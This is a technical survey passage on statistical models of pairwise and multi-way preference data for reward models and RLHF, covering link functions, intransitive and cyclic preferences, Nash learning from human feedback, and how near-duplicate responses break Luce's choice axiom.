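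With only two responses to a prompt, many link functions would fit equally well. A third response rules out many of them because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, the rate at which A beats C shows the link function's value at twice the gap, which is 90% for a logistic link and 91% for a normal one. Kallus proves that when the comparisons include enough combinations of gaps, including very small ones, the relative sizes of all the gaps are identifiable.

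One of Kallus's methods fits the best increasing curve to each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. This can make training unstable, so another method estimates the curve by averaging the verdicts on pairs with similar values of $h$, in a way that limits the effect of small errors in the curve. A third uses only the ranking of pairs. Kallus tested the methods on synthetic data and on Qwen3 models trained with UltraFeedback, to demonstrate that they can handle a wrong link. The gain over DPO should be small when the true link is normal, because the normal link is very close to the logistic, and larger when many verdicts are careless.

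All three methods still assume that one reward per response, passed through one curve, explains every comparison. Wills and colleagues study what happens to DPO when preferences don't have the form that its loss requires. Let $f(a,b)$ be the log-odds that raters prefer $a$ to $b$. If Bradley–Terry holds, then for any three responses

$$f(a,b)+f(b,c)+f(c,a)=0$$

which is the product rule in logarithms. They call the left side the curl. Squaring it and averaging over prompts and random triples of responses gives the "triangle-curl", which is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds.

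If A beats B and B beats C, each 75% of the time, the curl is zero when A beats C 90% of the time. At 91% the curl is $-0.12$, so even preferences with a consistent order can violate the condition. At 50% it is 2.20. The triangle-curl doesn't show which assumption has failed. A rate of 91% fits a single utility with Thurstone's normal link, and Kallus's methods could handle it, but a rate of 50% violates strong stochastic transitivity, so no choice of link would help.

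Wills and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on how far DPO's loss must stay above the best achievable value. The upper limit has one part that shrinks as the network grows and another that depends on the triangle-curl and doesn't shrink. The lower limit, which holds when the log-odds and scores are bounded, is proportional to the triangle-curl. In the example with 75%, 75% and 50%, if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best possible policy predicts 58% for A over B, 58% for B over C and 67% for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, and neither more data nor a larger model would improve them.

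## When one score per response does not fit the judgments

Even a perfectly trained reward model can fail to match its raters' judgments, for two reasons. First, some pairs may be harder to compare than others, even when the responses have a clear order, so the same gap in quality produces different rates of agreement. Second, the judgments may have no consistent order, because raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A better description of the noise can fix the first problem but not the second, because no set of scores can rank responses in a cycle.

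### Pairs that are hard to compare

In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. He and Natenzon's *Moderate Utility* describes the results for three of the rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and people chose each half the time. The third was slightly larger. People picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% over the one with a different shape.

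Area is a single number, so one latent utility per rectangle is correct. The results still violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the largest rectangle to win at least 85% of the time against each of the other two. Bradley–Terry, fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons, would predict that the largest rectangle beats the odd-shaped one 74% of the time instead of 67%, and the other one 78% instead of 85%. It would also predict that the odd-shaped rectangle beats the rectangle of equal area 57% of the time, because it loses less often to the largest one. A reward model could overrate a response in an unusual format for the same reason.

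He and Natenzon study models that divide the utility gap by a distance between the two options:

$$P(i\succ j)=F\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{d(i,j)}\right)$$

Here $F$ is an increasing, symmetric link function, and $d$ is larger for options that are less alike. They prove that choice probabilities fit this form if and only if they satisfy *moderate stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate higher than the lower of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. For example, if the two rates are 60% and 80%, A must beat C more than 60% of the time. This condition is stricter than weak transitivity and looser than strong transitivity.

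Thurstone's full equation is a special case in which $d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. Unequal or correlated noise can therefore explain the rectangles but never a cycle. A review that He and Natenzon quote found that strong transitivity was "frequently violated" in human choices, while the weak and moderate conditions often held. These results suggest that unequal or correlated noise is a more common problem than cycles, although the experiments did not involve chatbot answers.

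### Cycles in one person and in a group

In another 1969 article, Tversky looked for cycles in individual people's choices. He offered people a series of gambles in which the prize fell slightly and the chance of winning rose slightly from each gamble to the next. Some participants chose the larger prize when they compared neighboring gambles, whose chances looked about the same, but the better chance when they compared the first and last gambles. Tversky had used a preliminary session to select people who leaned this way, so his results don't show how common the pattern is.

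A rater of chatbot answers could similarly choose the shorter answer unless the other is clearly more accurate. If B is slightly longer and slightly more accurate than A, and C differs from B in the same way, this rater may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

A group can produce a cycle even if every member is perfectly consistent.

| Rater | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
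| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | None | A | B | C |

Each majority is two to one. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the three responses equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair. If the dataset has no comparisons of A with C, Bradley–Terry fits the other two pairs perfectly, ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. If the comparisons of A with B are missing instead, B ranks first. So the choice of pairs determines which response a reward model scores highest, and the problem cannot be detected from the incomplete data.

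The pooled percentages would look the same if one inconsistent person had answered repeatedly.

### Testing the fit

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test of whether comparisons fit one utility per item and a given link function, such as the logistic or the normal. The test fits the utilities to half of the comparisons and checks them on the other half. Suppose an item wins $z$ of $k$ comparisons with a rival in the second half, and the fitted model predicts a win rate of $\hat F$. The pair then contributes

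$$\frac{z(z-1)}{k(k-1)}-2\hat F\,\frac{z}{k}+\hat F^2$$

The first term, $z(z-1)/k(k-1)$, equals the square of the true win rate $p$ on average, whereas the square of the observed win rate would be too high on average. The whole expression therefore equals $(p-\hat F)^2$ on average, which is the squared error of the model's prediction. Makur and Singh add up these values and reject the model if the total exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by simulation so that they would reject a true model 5% of the time.

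Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from a public chatbot leaderboard, repeating it with many random splits of the data. With a few chatbots, about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold, but with 21 chatbots, about 60% did. The results were similar for Bradley–Terry and Case V. They suggest rating chatbots in groups of about nine.

The misfit could have causes other than intransitivity. Makur and Singh kept track of which answer voters saw first, so a tendency to favor the first answer would also count against the model. The test detects smaller errors as the number of items or comparisons grows, which may account for part of the rise from 10% to 60%. It can't check typical reward-model data, because it needs at least two comparisons of the same pair in the second half.

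For such data, a cruder measure is how often a fitted reward model gives the rejected response the higher score. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, found that an existing reward model did this in about 25% of its training pairs. Ordinary noise could account for all of these cases, since InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. Lochab and Zhang discarded these pairs before training their own model. Many were probably mislabeled, but any judgments that could not be fit with one score per response would have been discarded too.

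### How a mixture can look like incoherence

Language models also act as raters, and a developer can ask them the same question many times. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare 50 jokes, 50 cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 kinds of people whom a self-driving car might have to sacrifice. They asked each model about every pair in four wordings and both orders.

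They measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall expected from sampling noise around a single ordering. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, even with the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

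Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. In their mixture model, ranking $k$ has weight $\pi_k$ and its own Bradley–Terry scores $\theta_{ik}$, and a share $\alpha_k$ of its answers are coin flips:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

Suppose a language model uses each of the three rankings in the table above for a third of its answers. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, even though every answer follows a consistent ranking.

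The mixture predicted answers about unseen pairs better than Bradley–Terry in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and populations. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas, 59% of the weight went to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protects doctors and executives, and 15% to a third.

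Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the models' answers. That is right for true cycles such as GPT-OSS's, but choices between the rectangles also violate strong transitivity, and the rectangles can be put in a single order. The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. Fitting it to Gemma 4 31B's moral choices produced only one ranking, although those choices violated strong transitivity more than expected by chance under every wording and order.

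Several rankings can reflect confusion about a fact rather than several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st by population in its main ranking but third in two others, which had weights of 29% and 12%.

### Rewards with their own variance

Thurstone's Case III, which allows each specimen its own dispersion, has returned as the Gaussian reward model. A neural network gives each response a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and

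$$P(1\succ 2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

Bradley–Terry can express a split vote only as a small gap between scores. A Gaussian model can also express it as a large gap between noisy scores, but the votes can't be used to tell which is right. A 75% preference fits a gap of 0.95 if both scores have a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 1.91 if both have 2, and a gap of 1.51 if one has 1 and the other has 2.

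*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons don't determine the zero or the unit here either. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no preference probability. A developer could choose a zero and a unit if every response belonged to one connected set of comparisons, but raters compare only responses to the same prompt. The unit can therefore differ from prompt to prompt, and a larger standard deviation for a poem than for a bug fix need not mean that people disagree more about the poem. Many responses also appear in only one comparison, which can't determine both the gap between two means and the two standard deviations, so the network has to infer them from similar responses.

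Fang and colleagues add a different kind of data, which they call anchors. Each response receives two labels, which record whether its utility exceeds a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher one $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the probabilities of passing these thresholds, converted to standard deviations as Thurstone did. Then $z_k=(r-\tau_k)/s$, and solving the two equations gives

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

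With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 if 84% of people put it above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

Preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues took scores from an outside reward model or a DeepSeek language model and split them at two thresholds. They trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets with multiple votes per pair. For two of these datasets, the table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

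| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The learned variance made little difference without anchors. Adding them raised accuracy sharply on RewardBench but hardly at all on human preferences. The anchors add the judgment of a much stronger model, which could explain much of the gain regardless of variance. They also provide little information about human disagreement, since a judge that gives each response one score doesn't show how widely people's opinions vary. The fitted standard deviation may partly reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict from the text.

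The variance can still be useful. Fang and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt and chose among them by a low quantile of the reward distribution instead of its mean. This penalizes responses whose reward is uncertain, and a separate reward model gave the chosen responses higher scores.

Normal noise can't produce a cycle, but some other distributions can. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and treats a preference as one random rating exceeding another. Suppose A receives ratings of 2, 4 and 9 equally often, B receives 1, 6 and 8, and C receives 3, 5 and 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times out of nine. All three average 5, so reducing each distribution to its mean removes the cycle.

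### Scoring pairs instead of responses

A network that reads both responses together can learn any pattern of preferences, but comparing 100 responses with each other takes 4,950 runs, and its verdict may depend on which response comes first. The general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems. It reads each response once and gives it a vector $v$ instead of a score. In the simplest version, the vector has two coordinates, and the log-odds that raters prefer $i$ to $j$ are

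$$s(i,j)=v_{i1}v_{j2}-v_{i2}v_{j1}$$

Swapping the responses only reverses the sign. The formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$, so response $i$ beats every response less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, give each response odds of 2 to 1 over the next one counterclockwise, which matches the three raters in the table. If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $v_{i1}-v_{j1}$, which is Bradley–Terry.

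Longer vectors add more terms of the same form. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ coordinates are enough to represent any pattern of preferences among $k$ responses. On artificial cyclic preferences, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing.

But cycles leave little room for a response that everyone agrees is best. With two coordinates, the vectors in a cycle surround the center of the circle, so a fourth vector always loses to at least one of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that four coordinates solve this for some cycles, but that no fixed number does so for all. They therefore add an ordinary reward:

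$$s(i,j)=r_i-r_j+v_i^\top W v_j$$

The matrix $W$ makes the last term change sign when the responses swap places, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula. All the vectors have length 1, which limits the size of that term for a given prompt, so a response with a high enough reward beats every member of a cycle.

In the earlier case, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A and C split evenly, so the log-odds are 1.10, 1.10 and 0. Rewards of 0.37, 0 and $-0.37$ capture the ranking, and the cyclic part adds 0.73 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. A trained model separates the two parts less cleanly. The cyclic vectors should average zero, but in one of Huang and colleagues' models they averaged $(0.13,-0.51)$, so the cyclic part also contained some of the ranking. The size of the cyclic part is therefore an unreliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences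 are.

Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses.

| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference model, 2 coordinates | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General preference model, 4 coordinates | 56.40 | 69.69 |
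| Reward plus 2 cyclic coordinates | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Reward plus 4 cyclic coordinates | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The combined model outscores Bradley–Terry by at most 1.70 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama, while the general preference model alone scores below Bradley–Terry in three of four cases. These margins are about as large as the effects of minor design choices. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components of the combined model, its average changed by between $-1.14$ and $+0.58$ points, and the best Llama result, 71.25, came from a version without the limit on vector length. They also point to better results on questions with several equally good answers, but on Llama the advantage over Bradley–Terry on these questions is one question out of about 100.

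The benchmark also has correct answers, so a single score per response could in principle rank its responses perfectly. Any gain must therefore come from how well the models learned, not from their ability to represent cycles. Huang and colleagues found larger differences after training policies. With preference models built on Gemma, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with responses judged by GPT-4 Turbo, against 40.9% with Bradley–Terry. But the full method also used a different training algorithm.

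### A policy that no rival beats

If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response for a policy to learn. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore drop the reward. They train a model to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, and look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

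Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is how often a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. This is a game between two players who each choose a policy and whose win rates add up to 1. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution, and since both players have the same options, the solution wins at least half the time against any policy. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

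In the example with three raters, each response loses to one of the others two-thirds of the time. A policy that writes each response a third of the time wins as often as it loses against any other policy. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the term von Neumann winner. If some response is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others, the maximal lottery always selects it. It mixes responses only when the majority preferences form a cycle or include a tie.

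When majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, the maximal lottery selects each response with probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two. Suppose the three rankings in the table belong to 40%, 30% and 30% of raters. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The lottery selects A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, even though equally many raters rank B and C first. If the first group grows to 60%, the lottery always selects A.

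Munos and colleagues argue that their equilibrium solution reflects the diversity of preferences better than a reward does. In their example, majorities among three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle. Maximizing a fitted reward puts all the probability on one response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes switches it to another. The equilibrium keeps each response's probability close to a third and changes smoothly with the groups' sizes. The contrast is weaker under ordinary RLHF, because the fitted rewards here are almost equal and the KL penalty keeps the policy mixed. With groups of 32%, 34% and 34% of raters, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF would produce the three responses 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. Where no cycle or tie exists, the equilibrium gives a minority's favorite no more weight than reward maximization would.

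A policy that trains only against its latest opponent can cycle without reaching the equilibrium, like a rock–paper–scissors player who always beats the other's last move. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses as the opponent a mixture of the current policy and the initial one, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. The policy and the opponent each write a response, and the policy's reward is the estimated probability that its response wins.

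Munos and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game. Many older algorithms guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which would require storing many copies of a language model. The proof assumes that the policy can take any form, so it suggests but does not guarantee that a real language model will converge.

### The case for keeping one score

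Single scores can give inaccurate probabilities for many comparisons and still be useful. On the rectangles, Bradley–Terry's predictions are off by no more than about 7 percentage points, and it ranks the largest rectangle first. In the symmetrical three-way cycle, it gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, which is reasonable when no response should rank first.

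The best evidence for this position is that Skywork-Reward-V2 succeeded with better data and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Even Liu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 on their seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the earlier leader, which had 70 billion parameters. The point or so gained by adding a cyclic part is small next to an improvement of that kind.

However, the curation favors judgments that fit one score per response. In its large-scale stage, the pipeline keeps a pair without further checks if a Bradley–Terry reward model is confident that the existing label is right. Any set of scores must contradict at least one judgment in a cycle, and contradicted judgments are the least likely to be kept this way. Success on the filtered data therefore doesn't show that the original judgments were consistent.

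The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version scored 93.7 on RewardBench but only 70.6 on the PPE benchmark of human preferences, where GPT-4o scored 67.7. Noise, disagreement between raters and cycles could all contribute to the lower PPE score, and single votes on separate pairs aren't enough to distinguish these causes. A developer could distinguish them by asking the same raters to judge all three pairs in each of a few hundred sets of three responses, repeating each judgment several times.

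## When similar responses compete in larger choice sets

In his 1960 review of Luce's book, Debreu objected that the choice axiom goes wrong when some options are nearly the same. Economists now illustrate the objection with buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters prefer to drive and half prefer to take the blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in color. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1. Nobody cares about color, so the odds between the two buses are also 1 to 1, and Luce's formula gives each option a third of the commuters. But a second color of bus gives drivers no reason to switch, so half of the commuters should still drive and the two buses should split the other half.

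In 1977 Luce valued the axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", the source of the title of Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues' 2021 article. The commuters violate it without doing anything irrational. The violation would not show up in pairwise data, because each of the three pairs splits evenly.

The problem is much worse for text than for transport, because almost any response has a huge number of near-duplicates. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) imagine three messages that guess somebody's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are evenly divided between dogs and cats, adding "feline" shouldn't reduce the share who choose "dog", but Luce's formula cuts it from a half to a third.

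### How the majority's favorite can lose

Xu and colleagues work with two kinds of raters. Sixty percent like type 1 responses, 40% like type 2, and each rater is indifferent between responses of the type they like. Suppose these raters pick the best of three responses, two of type 1 and one of type 2. The majority splits its votes, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Luce's formula can reproduce these shares exactly, but only if the type 2 response has the higher reward:

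$$r_2-r_1=\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}=\ln\frac{4}{3}\approx 0.29$$

If the same raters compare one response of each type, 60% choose type 1, and type 1's fitted reward is higher by $\ln(3/2)$, or about 0.41. Collecting more choices from the set of three would make the reward gap estimated from that set more precise, but the estimate would still be wrong.

In practice, a language model often generates the responses in each set, so the mix varies. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that it writes a type 1 response, and $n$ the number of responses per set. With enough data, the reward model prefers type 2 whenever the share of raters who like type 1 is below

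$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^n}{1-\zeta^n-(1-\zeta)^n}$$

This is the average share of type 1 responses in sets that contain both types. A rater who picked at random from those sets would choose type 1 at this rate. If raters choose type 1 less often, their choices count as evidence against it under Luce's formula, even when most raters like it best.

A mixed pair always contains one response of each type, so the threshold $F$ is 0.5 for any $\zeta$, and the majority's favorite wins. For larger sets, $F$ depends on $\zeta$. At $\zeta=0.8$, it is $0.3904/0.5888\approx0.66$ for sets of four.

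| Responses per set ($\zeta=0.8$) | Share of raters that type 1 needs to come out ahead |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 60% |
| 4 | More than 66% |
| 5 | More than 70% |
| Very many | More than 80% |

The bias works against whichever type of response the language model writes more often. This is a problem because a reasonably good model will mostly write the type that people like.

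Xu and colleagues prove that DPO fails under the same condition. In their simulations, the starting policy produced type 1 responses 80% of the time. Policies trained on many pairs ended up producing type 1 consistently, while those trained on larger sets produced type 2. The reversal was this complete partly because their version of the KL penalty weakens relative to the reward as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty of $\beta=0.1$, training on sets of four would still reduce type 1 responses from 80% to about 17%, while training on pairs would raise them above 99%.

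### An experiment with one question

To test whether this happens in a real reward model, Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer it concisely and GPT-4 more informatively. They built two training sets of 800 queries each, one with a single response from each model and the other with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the raters, telling it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time with either number of responses.

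They then trained reward models built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted the choice about 70% of the time, the best any model could do without knowing which instruction the simulated rater had received. The model trained on sets of four had an accuracy below 50% and tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

The design leaves little doubt about the cause of the reversal, but GPT-4's share of the choices was close to the point where the ranking flips. Three of the four responses in each larger set came from GPT-4, so GPT-4 needed more than 75% of the choices to rank higher, and it received about 70%. At 80%, the reward model should have ranked the two kinds of response correctly, but with odds of 4 to 3 between them instead of 4 to 1. Xu and colleagues report results for a single prompt (others gave similar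 results, they write), and the simulated raters followed two instructions that fit the theory's two types. They didn't train a policy on the resulting rewards. The experiment confirms that a neural network reproduces the formula's error, but it doesn't measure how often human raters and ordinary prompts would produce a reversal.

### When log-probability serves as the reward

Some training methods run into trouble with duplicates even on pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to produce a policy that reflects the range of people's preferences, so with these raters it should write type 1 responses 60% of the time. It applies Luce's formula with the policy's own probabilities as the weights, which makes log-probability the reward. When 60% of raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, fitting the pair requires

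$$\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_2)}=\frac{3}{2}$$

This holds for every individual type 1 response against every individual type 2 response. But a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 across all of them. If there are 10 type 1 responses and $|M_2|$ type 2 responses, the totals for the two types are in the ratio $10\times3$ to $|M_2|\times2$, and the policy writes type 1 with probability

$$\frac{15}{15+|M_2|}$$

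With 10 type 2 responses, this is 60%, as intended. It falls to 13% with 100 and 1.5% with 1,000, although the raters' preferences are the same. Xu and colleagues prove that sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), another method that compares log-probabilities directly, fails in the same way. They expect both methods to favor long responses, since an idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten.

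DPO avoids this on pairs because it measures each response's probability relative to its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes type 1 responses 80% of the time and $\beta=1$, DPO multiplies the 4-to-1 odds by 1.5. The trained policy then writes type 1 responses 86% of the time, however many wordings each type has.

### Which kinds of feedback are affected

Ordinary pairwise reward modeling largely escapes these failures, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Their raters split 60–40 between the types and evenly within each type, and Bradley–Terry can fit those preferences exactly. IIA is still false for these raters, but a reward model trained on pairs is not fitted to choices among three responses. Duplicates can affect pairwise data in another way when raters disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which adding a third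 option reversed RLHF's ranking of the other two. That result violates Kenneth Arrow's independence condition, not Luce's.

Larger choice sets are common enough for the objection to matter. It applies directly to Ziegler and colleagues' best-of-four choices. Xu and colleagues point to tools that offer a customer service agent several suggested replies, from which the agent picks one. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, applies Luce's formula to one good response and several bad ones, with DPO's implicit rewards as the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reward models on whole rankings, partly because such models suit GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates a group of responses to each prompt. The guide also claims that these models learn an absolute reward scale. That is false for the Plackett–Luce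 model it presents, since adding a constant to every reward still leaves the probabilities unchanged. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reports experiments on personalized fine-tuning, uses the same formulas to compare language models that people have ranked.

Developers can also split a larger judgment into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Xu and colleagues suggest that this might be more robust, but that depends on what the raters provided. If they only pick a favorite, the natural approach is to count that response as beating each of the others. In the example with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, a given type 1 response then beats the type 2 response in 30% of sets and loses to it in 40%, so the vote for type 1 is still split. A full ranking solves the problem because the 60% who like type 1 place both type 1 responses above the type 2 response.

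| What raters do with two type 1 responses and one type 2 | Model | Fitted odds of type 1 against type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare them in pairs | Bradley–Terry | 3 to 2 (correct) |
| Pick the best of three | Luce | 3 to 4 |
| Pick the best of three, split into wins over the others | Bradley–Terry | 3 to 4 |
| Rank all three, split into all pairs | Bradley–Terry | 3 to 2 (correct) |
| Rank all three | Plackett–Luce | 2 to 1 |

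Plackett–Luce puts the types in the right order here but exaggerates the majority. A standard argument for using it assumes that the model is true. Under that assumption, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that the full ranking likelihood makes better use of the data than splitting rankings into pairs, though both lead to the right reward. If similar responses make the model false, pairs may be safer. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Lee, Yi and Oh also found that splitting rankings into pairs gave better empirical results than Plackett–Luce, with less computation.

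The evidence for training on larger sets comes mostly from settings where raters can't disagree. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extended DPO to choices from sets of five. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, a Llama 3 8B model trained with Luce's formula won 48.1% of comparisons, against 40.2% for DPO on pairs. After adjustment for response length, the win rates were 41.3% and 41.2%. A single Skywork reward model selected every preferred response in the training data, so the data contained no groups of raters with opposing tastes.

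Tang and Feng obtained their highest unadjusted win rate, 53.0%, with a model that does not satisfy IIA. Their Mallows-type model assumes one underlying ranking and multiplies an option's chance of being chosen by a constant factor for every better option in the set. Removing a middle option therefore changes the odds between the other two. But if the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, the best-fitting ranking still puts the type 2 response on top, because people choose it most often. To handle duplicates, a model needs to represent which responses are alike.

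### Testing independence on real choices

Luce proposed testing the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by checking whether the odds between two options are the same when people choose from a pair and from a set of three. He estimated that this would take thousands of choices. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) describe economists' later search for better tests in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*. McFadden, Tye and Train published the first formal tests in 1977, but other researchers found them biased even in large samples. Several replacements, including one by Hausman and McFadden, fit the choice model with and without one option and check whether the estimates change. In simulations by Cheng and Long, these tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even with extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it when it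 was false.

Seshadri and Ugander proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. If $d$ is the sum of the sizes of all the choice sets in which IIA might fail, any test that is reliable in the worst case needs a number of choices at least proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. With 30 responses, a test that covers every set of two or more has a $d of about 16 billion and a $\sqrt{d}$ of about 127,000. A test that covers only pairs has a $d$ of 870 and a $\sqrt{d}$ of about 30, but it can check only the product rule that Bradley–Terry implies. Testing IIA across all choice sets is impractical for large collections because IIA can fail in so many different ways.

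Failures caused by duplicates are much easier for a developer to test for, because the theory predicts where they will occur. Suppose raters see two wordings of one answer, plus a different answer. If 60% of raters prefer each wording to the different answer, and they split evenly between the wordings, Luce's formula predicts that 25% will choose the different answer from all three. If raters treat the wordings as duplicates, 40% will. With 200 raters comparing one wording with the different answer and another 200 choosing from all three, the two predictions would be more than three standard errors apart.

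### Nested logit

Economists' oldest remedy is the nested logit, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and McFadden developed in the 1970s. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) describes its purpose as preventing similar options from gaining an artificial advantage. The analyst sorts options into groups called nests, such as "car" and "bus", and options in the same nest share part of their noise. The model is equivalent to a choice in two steps. With $u_j$ for the utility of option $j$ and $\lambda_l$ for the dissimilarity of the options in nest $l$, define

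$$W_l=\sum_{j\in l}e^{u_j/\lambda_l}$$

The person picks a nest and then an option within it, with probabilities

$$P(l)=\frac{W_l^{\lambda_l}}{\sum_m W_m^{\lambda_m}},\qquad P(j\,|\,l)=\frac{e^{u_j/\lambda_l}}{W_l}$$

If every $\lambda$ is 1, this is Luce's formula. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the options in a nest become perfect substitutes, and a nest with two identical buses attracts no more people than a nest with one.

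In the two-type example, the two type 1 responses can share a nest. To match the 60% of raters who choose one of them, each type 1 response must have a utility advantage of $\ln 1.5-\lambda\ln 2$ over the type 2 response. That is $-0.29$ at $\lambda=1$ (Luce's wrong answer), 0.06 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.41 as $\lambda$ approaches 0. All of these values fit the choices from this one set equally well, so those choices can't show which type is better. Direct comparisons between the types can, because they fix the advantage at 0.41 and therefore $\lambda$ at 0.

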